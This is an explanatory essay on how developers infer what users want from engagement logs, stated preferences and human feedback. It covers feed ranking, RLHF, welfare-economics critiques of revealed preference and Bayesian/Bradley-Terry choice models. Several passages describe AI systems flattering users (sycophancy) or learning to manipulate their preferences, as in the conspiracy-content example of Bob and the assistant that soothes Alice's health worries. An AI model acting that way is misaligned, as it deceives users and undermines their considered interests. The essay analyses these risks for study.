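# Behaviour, Stated Preferences and Human Feedback as Data for Learning What Users Want

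## Three kinds of data about what users want

Recommender systems, which fill social media feeds and video homepages, pick a few items for each user from a very large pool. Chat assistants built on large language models write answers to whatever users type. The developers of both try to give users what they want, and tune their systems towards some measure of it. Nobody can observe wants directly, so the measure has to rely on one or more of three kinds of evidence: what users do, what they say they want, and how people judge particular outputs.

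The three kinds of data can conflict even for one person. Suppose someone uses an assistant to think through a job offer. She has written in her settings that she wants concise answers, but the usage log shows that she spends the most time on long ones. When she asks whether she is right to turn the offer down, she gives a thumbs-up to the answer that agrees with her. A developer who relied on the setting would shorten the answers, one who relied on the log would lengthen them, and one who relied on the rating would make the assistant more agreeable. None of these records establishes what she would endorse if she were well informed and had thought it over. People dispute how to define these considered interests, but without some such standard it would make no sense to call any of the records misleading.

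### What people do

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person does or chooses. On digital products, the inference rests mostly on engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or spending time watching. Retention is a separate measure, taken per user rather than per item, of whether someone comes back over the following days or months. Users produce both kinds of data just by using the product, and the platform pays little beyond the cost of logging. Every item on the screen can yield a record, including those the user scrolls past.

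In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases, without first assuming that a buyer's satisfaction can be measured. If a shopper buys bundle *a* when she could have afforded bundle *b*, her choice reveals a preference for *a* over *b*. Samuelson also needed her to be consistent, meaning she must not pick *b* on another day when she can again afford *a*. The observer therefore has to know what else she could have bought and assume that her tastes did not change between purchases. In a textbook market, prices and her budget show what else she could have bought. A viewing log provides much less information about her alternatives, because it lists what the feed displayed but omits whatever else she might have done with the evening.

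Platforms put behaviour to a more statistical use than Samuelson did. A model trained on past logs estimates, for each user and each candidate item, the probability of each kind of action. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and the items with the highest totals go to the top of the feed. X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually clear view of this, having released its ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported. In the documentation of that May, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on a post, following its author, marking it "not interested" and reporting it. The score is

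score = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

with positive weights on actions such as likes and reposts and negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports.

Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50 (the weights are invented). A post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A second post, with chances of 5%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25. The second post ranks higher, although users are less likely to like it and more likely to report it. If a reply counted only 2, the order would reverse. The company can learn from its log how likely a reply is, but somebody there has to decide how much weight to give it.

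Platforms often want to choose the weights that bring people back over the long run. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution, since experiments large and long enough to try many combinations are impractical and estimates from logs are confounded by unobserved differences between users. In one coarse change, in 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mixture of clicks and watch time, after which clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. These practices are usually called "optimizing for engagement". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) uses the phrase to mean ranking by the probability of targeted reactions, and adds that platforms also use many other signals because such ranking may or may not optimise for value.

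### What people say they want

A stated preference is one that a person reports in words, settings or survey answers. People have to stop what they are doing to report one, so this data is scarce. Platforms run surveys asking whether a post was worth the user's time or how satisfied she is with the product overall, but these yield orders of magnitude less data than observed engagement, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Survey answers can be more representative than engagement logs, though. Platforms typically show the question to a random sample of users, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, whereas a small share of heavy users often accounts for most of the engagement.

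Settings provide even less data. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than the follow button. Defaults also matter a good deal, so an untouched setting is poor evidence of what a user wants. According to an internal Meta document that surfaced in a court case, only 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hides like counts, but 35% kept it on when Meta turned it on for them.

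Economists began asking people what they wanted when they had no purchases to observe. There is no market in clean air or an unspoiled view, and no sales record for a product that does not exist yet. Researchers in transport, marketing and environmental economics therefore described the good in a survey and asked what people would pay for it, or which of several options they would choose. Past behaviour can sometimes be used to predict demand for a new good too. Daniel McFadden forecast demand for San Francisco's BART railway before it was built, using data on journeys people already made. But surveys have another advantage over sales data, because researchers can vary one feature at a time. If every fast car on a dealer's lot is also German and expensive, researchers cannot tell from the sales figures how much buyers value the speed and how much they value the brand.

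Platforms collect too few survey answers to rank a feed with, so they train a model to predict what each user would have answered about each item and add the prediction to the weighted sum. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using such surveys. One reported a weak correlation, typically about 0.2, between predicted and actual answers. The models also use engagement data, so much of what enters the ranking as "survey response" is predicted partly from behaviour.

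Assistants can use a stated preference more directly, because the user's words are the input and nothing needs to be inferred from a log. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt as a signal, given before the model acts, that sets out the goal, constraints and format without changing the model's parameters. A saved profile or standing instruction ("keep it concise") works in much the same way; the product adds the text to the model's input in each conversation. But the model has to be good at following instructions, which developers have taught it largely through the third kind of data.

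### How people judge an output

Feedback here means a person's judgment of a particular output after seeing it. It can be a comparison between two answers, a rating of one answer or a thumbs-up. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common format is a comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and marks a scale from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Developers usually reduce the mark to a chosen answer and a rejected one. The chosen answer was only judged better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

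Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these judgments into a trained assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
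2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. It gives any answer a single number.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

The last step uses no human labels. The reward model scores answers in place of the judges, so a modest number of comparisons can influence a very large number of answers. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

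Those judges were a team of 40 contractors, although most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's paid annotators also wrote the prompts, then chose between two responses according to criteria they had been given. A paid rater who reads an exchange about a job offer has time and written guidelines, and no job at stake. The woman with the offer knows far more about her own situation, but she is hoping for a particular answer. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's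 interests. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert also leaves open whether labels made at work apply to end users.

Lambert estimates that a paid human preference judgment in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. Many developers now use AI judgments to replace or supplement human ones. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, which buys at most about half a million human judgments at those prices. Users' own feedback costs the developer almost nothing per item, but it arrives only when users choose to respond. Products collect it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or by showing two answers side by side and asking which is better. Some companies train on the results, and others only use them to compare models. Lambert writes that professional workforces still generate the preference datasets for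 the most popular language models.

### Cases that fit more than one description

Unlike the signals in the job-offer example, many real signals fit more than one of the three kinds. Following an account on X is a standing instruction, because the list of followed accounts determines which posts enter one of the two pools that feed the ranking. It is also engagement, because the probability that a user will follow a post's author is one of the fifteen predictions in the score. Blocking also plays both roles, since it removes the author's posts and a predicted block lowers a post's ranking. Cunningham and colleagues likewise list "follow" both among user controls and among the engagements that matter most for retention.

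A "like" on a social network resembles a thumbs-up in an assistant, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement because, unlike a control, it doesn't directly change what the feed shows, and because other people can see it. Someone may like a photograph more to greet a friend than to judge the picture. A thumbs-up in a chat window is normally private and refers to the answer above it, so it belongs with feedback.

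Edits are harder to classify because a user who rewrites an assistant's draft is both finishing her document, which is behaviour, and correcting a specific output, which is feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes three ways to learn from the same edit. A developer can treat the edited text as preferred to the draft, treat it as an example to imitate, or use the edit to measure how much work the draft left undone. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) used the third method, with GPT-4 playing the user, and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user had to insert, delete or replace.

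Code completion produces a lighter version of the same signal in much greater volume. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, of the software company Cursor, describe a model that proposes a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. A programmer who presses Tab is judging the suggestion, but is also simply continuing to work.

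Complaints in follow-up messages perhaps mix these kinds of data the most. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and says how to fix it, or asks for missing information. The paper calls all four "implicit feedback", but Sharma and colleagues apply that term to clicks and viewing time, so readers can't tell from the term alone which kind of data a paper used.

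Counts of such messages vary widely. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports 101 cases in 300 conversations read by hand. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. A share of all conversations includes those that ended after one answer, which have no later message that could contain feedback.

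A complaint can also carry a new stated preference. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. This would be unfair as feedback on the recipe, since nobody had mentioned a diet, but it is valuable information about the user. It would be a mistake to train a model to serve everyone vegan pasta. The researchers had a language model judge whether each complaint should apply to all future users who ask the same question. The model judged that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer marked 86.1% of a sample of its verdicts as correct. The remaining complaints, roughly half, were about one person's wishes or situation.

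Even an ordinary rater's comparison can be called either human feedback or a stated preference. Ouyang and colleagues call their contractors' rankings "stated preferences", and the textbook section *Preferences* also classes the ranking of AI outputs this way. The usage follows economics, where a choice between options in a survey counts as stated. There is still good reason to treat feedback separately, because asking for concise answers in general is a different act from preferring a particular short answer to a long one, and a developer needs different assumptions to infer what the user wants from each.

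| Source | What it records directly | What a developer must assume to read it as a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action on an item the system displayed | The user had real alternatives and acted because she valued the item |
| Retention | A return to the product | She came back because earlier use had served her |
| Survey answers | A reply to one wording at one moment | She understood the question as intended, and people who answer resemble people who do not |
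| Settings and written instructions | A choice or sentence given in advance | She foresaw the cases it would apply to and has not changed her mind |
| Thumbs and comparisons from users | A verdict on one output, from those who respond | She could tell whether the answer was good, and judged it on that |
| Comparisons from paid raters | A choice between outputs under written guidelines | The rater's verdict matches that of the person who has the problem |
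| Edits and accepted suggestions | The difference between the system's text and the text the user kept | The changes correct faults in the draft, and what she left alone satisfied her |

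## What counts as a user's considered interest

A click or a rating is misleading if it leads a developer to a wrong conclusion about the user's considered interests, even if the record itself is accurate. The woman with the job offer did spend longer on the long answers, but a developer who concludes from her log that she wants long answers is wrong if on reflection she would prefer short ones.

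Some critics of this standard think that people can be wrong about their own good even when they are informed and reflective. Others doubt that an outsider can work out what someone would endorse under conditions that person isn't in.

### Six possible targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system serving one person could aim at. A case from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, helps distinguish them. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

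Suppose also that Alice has ordered fast food on most evenings this month, has not opened test results showing dangerously high blood pressure, and thinks eating meat is wrong.

| Target | What the assistant should do | Alice's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Order the food if the latest instruction counts, refuse if the first one binds |
| Intentions | What she means by her words | Work out whether she meant the ban to hold at moments like this |
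| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Order the food, as on most evenings |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Order it only if she would still want it after reading the results |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Protect her health, though her autonomy is also part of her good |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her lights or society's | Leave out the meat |

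Gabriel finds problems with aligning an agent to instructions, intentions or behaviour. An agent that takes instructions literally gives people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. An agent that follows intentions can handle loosely worded instructions, but the intentions can rest on false information or aim at harm. Behaviour is easier to observe, but many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour. It also covers only the situations people meet, which leaves out most emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future.

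Aiming at informed preferences removes mistakes of fact and reasoning. But the developer cannot infer these preferences from the data alone, because someone has to decide what correction to apply. Gabriel, following David Hume, notes that a fully informed person who reasons well can still want something self-destructive. An objective account of interests would exclude that, and people agree fairly widely that health, security and relationships are good for a person. But an act that harms others, such as stealing, may also be in someone's interest. Gabriel ends up favouring moral principles, which can combine a user's direction with limits that protect others.

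As used here, "considered interests" are closest to informed preferences. This view makes the user the final judge of her own interests, which an objective account would not. Its drawback is that it needs a separate rule for harm to other people.

### Why choosing something does not make it good for the chooser

Practitioners rely heavily on revealed preferences because behaviour logs are so easy to collect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that these preferences are not a sufficient target, giving the example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. Welfare economists debated the same inference from choice to benefit long before ranked feeds existed.

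In essays from the 1970s, Amartya Sen criticized inferring people's welfare from their choices. People sometimes act from commitment, as when they keep a promise or join a boycott while expecting to be worse off for it, and their choices then show what they think they ought to do. Sen later added that people adapt to what they can get. Someone who has had few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others, he wrote in a passage that Gabriel quotes, so her modest demands are poor evidence that she needs little.

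The philosopher Daniel Hausman emphasizes in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that a choice depends on what someone believes her options are as well as on what she wants. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, but his choice does not show that he preferred death to a life with her. Similarly, a user's click on a headline reflects what she expected to find, which may differ from what the article contains. Hausman still accepts choices as evidence of welfare when people are well informed, competent to judge and choosing for their own benefit.

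In a 2009 paper, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the basis of welfare economics while deciding which choices should count. They describe each choice by the available options and by the "ancillary conditions", such as which option was the default. Option *x* is unambiguously better for a person than *y* if she never picks *y* when *x* is also available. If her choice between them changes with the default, the method does not rank them. An analyst can fill some of these gaps by discarding choices people made while misperceiving their situation. For example, American visitors to London sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, which does not show that they prefer to be hit.

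Bernheim and Rangel's method can leave large gaps. Roughly a third of users seem to keep whichever option is the default in Meta's setting for hiding like counts, and the method can't be used to determine what those users want unless there is a reason to discard the choices made under one of the defaults, such as evidence that people never noticed the setting.

### The objection that there is no true preference underneath

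The economist Robert Sugden thinks this kind of repair rests on a false picture of the mind. In a 2016 paper, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that behavioural welfare economists imagine an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. On this view, the economist's job is to remove the errors and recover what the inner agent wants. The three find no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

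A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She already knows what both are and how they affect her health, so she couldn't work out which choice was the mistake by getting more information. It also isn't illogical for her to be tempted by what is in front of her. An economist who says she "really" prefers fruit is using some further standard, quite possibly the economist's own view of what she should eat. Sugden would rather judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, including people whose preferences are inconsistent.

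This objection is much stronger against some corrections than others. Romeo and the pedestrian would disown their choices as soon as they learned one fact, so an observer can call those choices mistaken without assuming any view about how to live. Learning one fact wouldn't make someone disown the choice of the cake. A developer has good reason to say that a log is misleading when a user misread a button or opened an article that wasn't what its headline promised. The claim that she doesn't "really" want another hour of short videos needs more support, ideally her own verdict when someone asks her about it later, though even that verdict comes from one moment and one frame of mind.

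A feed's developer would still face the problem under Sugden's alternative, since something has to determine which of a million posts comes first. Even if the developer let users choose among ranking rules, so few people use such controls that nearly everyone would still get the default.

### Whether preferences are the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to using preferences as the target of alignment at all. They call the dominant approach "preferentist". It models a person as approximately maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and treats an AI system as aligned with that person if the system maximises the same function.

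Models of how people decide usually add random error to rational choice, but human errors are often systematic. People respond to framing, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and misjudge small probabilities. These models also represent preferences with a utility function, which requires that a person can compare any two outcomes. Someone torn between a career and caring for a parent may not have ranked the two, and there may be no ranking for her to discover.

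Preferences also rest on reasons. Suppose a woman prefers one job because she thinks the work is more honest. A system that stores only her ranking of the jobs can't predict that she would reverse it if she learned that the firm cheats its customers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences cannot serve as the target for an assistant that helps with everything, because they change with time and context.

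Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards of its role, meaning an ideal of what a good assistant does. They argue that everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate them. People already judge accountants by the standards of their role. How well an accountant has done depends a great deal on the client's wishes, but an accountant who helps a client commit fraud has not done well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale.

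The best answer to this critique is probably that an assistant held to the standards of its role would still have to learn users' preferences. Any plausible ideal of a good assistant would include finding out what Alice wants, which requires her words, her behaviour or her ratings. A reward function can also represent more than preferences, since raters can score whether an answer meets a guideline, as Meta's did for Llama 2, just as they can score whether they like it. Carroll and colleagues, whose first author also co-wrote the critique, use "preferences" broadly and let a person's evaluations depend on beliefs and emotions as well as tastes. In practice, the company that builds an assistant also writes its standards, and users' own preferences are one of the few checks on that company.

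This answer addresses the complaint about reasons better than the one about comparability, because a reward model still gives every answer a single number, whatever that number is supposed to measure. This hardly matters for a request to shorten an email, but it might matter a lot for advice on whether to leave a sick parent and take a job abroad.

### Preferences that will not hold still

Both sides of that dispute accept that preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people partly construct their preferences as they act and answer questions. They cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes its results as survival rates rather than death rates, even though the odds are the same. If they are right, answering a survey may help to form the preference that the survey records.

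In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how much people's answers change over a few days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not remember them. Participants completed up to five sessions within two weeks. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

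On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to decide were also slightly less consistent, which suggests that carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistency.

The researchers then trained a small model on each participant's choices. They had sorted participants by how stable their answers were and how stable the decision rule that best fitted each session was. The model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For the unstable group, predictions also got worse as time passed after training, and this decline was clear in three of four tests.

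Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should discount the later answers in the first case and trust them in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The difficulty of telling fatigue from reflection probably applies to assistants too, but the percentages may not, since they come from laypeople's moral judgments about strangers, made over days and with nothing at stake.

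### Preferences that the system changes

A feed or an assistant that learns from its users may have an incentive to change their minds, which nobody in the kidney study was trying to do. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to show when this incentive arises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed function *R* scores each action. In their model, the function is *R*_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and the system's actions can change θ.

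In one example, Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories, and a system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. He would initially score being shown the content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the system acts three times, the best policy depends on whether it is scored by Bob's initial preferences or by those he has as a believer.

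| Whose scores count | Total for showing it three times | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Show it |
| Bob as he ends up | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Show it |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement come closest to scoring each step by Bob as he is at that step, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. RLHF can resemble scoring by Bob as he is at the end, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Both comparisons are simplified. Scoring by the original Bob can also go wrong, although it looks safer. If he starts out as a believer, the best policy under that scoring is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he stops believing.

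Making the system more short-sighted is only a partial remedy. When the scoring follows Bob's current state, converting him scores lower than leaving him as he is over one step, and the same over two. But a system with a longer view would avoid clickbait, which gains attention at once and reduces trust later.

The paper compares eight objectives, and each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system can hardly act. One objective that the paper proposes permits influence only when every version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as what would have happened had the system done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition.

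We can't tell from the numbers alone which Bob to trust. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise, is pushed into it by a coach and comes to love it, and most people would approve of the coach. Requiring that the user be informed helps with Bob, since a well-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theory, but it helps less with Alice. In another version of her story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She may know every relevant fact and still end up content with her fast food and glad of the assistant's influence, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

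A definition of considered interests therefore has to cover how someone came to hold her view as well as how well informed it is. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers should govern an AI system's influence on what people want, so that changes remain free of manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. This leaves open whether Alice's earlier or later self should judge the change. A developer can be confident that something has gone wrong if both would object, but can't settle the question from the data if only one would.

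### How developers state the aim

Companies that train assistants have to write down some answer to what counts as a user's considered interest. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models now take more consequential actions, and so need to understand people's intentions and values when instructions don't cover a situation.

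The new text addresses the paternalism problem. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI criticises both a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and raise such points when appropriate. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it later, but the model must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. OpenAI uses something like informed preferences to decide what the model should bring up, but leaves the choice with the user. Under this rule, the assistant would probably remind Alice of her earlier request and, if she insisted, order the food.

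The revised Spec also gives some evidence of what users want more weight than other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should use past conversations and memories to infer a user's preferences, and adapt its style to what people like. A user can also ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but OpenAI requires her to state that preference. The model should not infer that she wants a slanted answer merely because it predicts she would enjoy one.

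Anthropic writes in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that it does not want Claude to do this. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. Anthropic considers dependence on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and can reasonably rely on Claude for that. Anthropic also warns against paternalism.

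These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes. This request falls some way short of the negotiation among all affected parties that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

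## How preferences are inferred from choices, and what choices leave open

OpenAI wants its models to infer a user's preferences from past conversations. This requires a rule for inferring what someone wants from what they did, and any such rule depends on assumptions about how people choose. Samuelson assumed that shoppers never contradict themselves. Participants in the kidney study sometimes contradicted themselves within a single session, and machine learning researchers use rules that allow for error.

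### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as choices that carry information about what a person wants. They developed the idea for robots. A reward function, *r*, gives a number to each thing the robot might do, and the robot has to work out which *r* the person has in mind. This takes four steps:

1. List the options she was choosing among. These make up the choice set.
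2. Translate each option into robot behaviour, because *r* can only score behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call this translation the grounding function, ψ.
3. Assume that she was more likely to choose an option if it led to a better outcome, using the Boltzmann rule below.
4. Update the probability of each candidate *r* by Bayes' rule. Multiply its earlier probability by the probability it gave to the choice she actually made, then rescale so that the total is 1.

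The Boltzmann rule gives the probability that she picks option *c*:

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

The sum runs over every option *c*′ in the choice set. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. If β is negative, she tends to pick worse options. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule by supposing that people settle for outcomes that fall short of the best by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description, but only the Boltzmann rule adds no further assumptions.

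Different signals need different choice sets and groundings, but the formula stays the same.

| Signal | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two movements on display | That movement |
| Demonstration | Every movement she could have demonstrated | That movement |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot's arm | The planned movement, bent to pass through the new position |
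| Language | Every instruction she could have given | An average over all movements that comply with it |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Stopping there and staying still, or carrying on as planned |

The unchosen options matter as much as the chosen one. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so whatever it was about to do was probably bad. Editing a writing assistant's draft is much like correcting a robot, and stopping its answer halfway is much like switching a robot off. Jeon and colleagues also point out that the same rule can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities.

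*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) uses this framework to compare how much each type of feedback reveals about the reward function. With a budget of five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each demonstration is treated as better than many alternatives at once. Comparisons ruled out the most when queries were unlimited, because they can rank any movement against any other. Even unlimited feedback left some reward functions indistinguishable if it all came from one environment. The same is probably true of assistants, so a thousand choices between short and long recipes might not show how much detail someone wants about a diagnosis.

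### The rule inside RLHF

Comparisons are the simplest case, and the one that RLHF uses. With two answers, A and B, the sum in the Boltzmann rule has two terms. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × *r*(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry rule, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Only the gap between the two scores matters. If β is 1, a gap of 0 means raters split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% choose A, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

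In RLHF, *r* is the reward model, a neural network. Developers train it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry rule. They get one best-fitting *r*, whereas the Bayesian update would keep a probability for every candidate. They also usually fix β in advance, often at 1, for all raters and comparisons.

Doubling β and halving every score produces the same predictions, so the value chosen for β doesn't affect which answer scores higher. For the same reason, a developer can't tell from the choices whether raters have a strong preference or judge carefully. If 73% of raters choose A, the raters may care a lot about the difference but judge carelessly, or care a little but judge carefully.

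### What one choice shows

Suppose a developer starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a user, "prefers short" and "prefers long". Under each hypothesis, the answer the user prefers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The user sees a short answer and a long one, and chooses the long one.

If β is 1, a user who prefers long answers makes this choice with probability 0.73, and a user who prefers short ones makes it with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule then gives "prefers long" a probability of

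(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

If β is 3, the same choice moves the probability to 0.95, because a more reliable chooser would rarely pick the answer she likes less. Three choices at β = 1 provide as much evidence as one at β = 3.

Now suppose the developer doesn't know whether β is 1 or −1, and thinks the two equally likely. A user with β = −1 picks the answer she likes less 73% of the time. Averaged over both values of β, the probability that a user picks the long answer is one half whether she prefers long answers or short ones, so her choice gives no information about which she prefers. The table shows how the probability of "prefers long" changes if she chooses the long answer every time and her β stays the same.

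| What the developer assumes about β | After 1 choice | After 3 choices | After 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| β is 3 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| β is 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| β is 1 with 90% probability, otherwise −1 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| β is equally likely to be 1 or −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the probability never rises above 0.90, however many choices the developer sees. After enough choices, the developer is sure that the user either prefers long answers and chooses well or prefers short answers and chooses badly. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so the developer can favour one only because of the 90% assumed at the start.

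### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine what a person prefers. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. The theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so collecting more behavioural data does not help.

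Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.
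- She is perfectly anti-rational, and wants the opposite of everything she does.

Explaining a person's choices as perfectly rational takes revealed preference to its extreme, because it leaves no room for mistakes. Reversing both her preferences and her planner in any realistic account of her also gives an explanation that is about equally simple. Favouring simpler explanations can't rule these out, and will tend to select the absurd ones if the true account of human bias is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is complicated but do not prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language.

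They illustrate the problem with a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards probably beat his. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Both explanations fit the call, even though the aims are opposites. Watching her play on other occasions would help only an observer who already assumes that she acts fairly sensibly.

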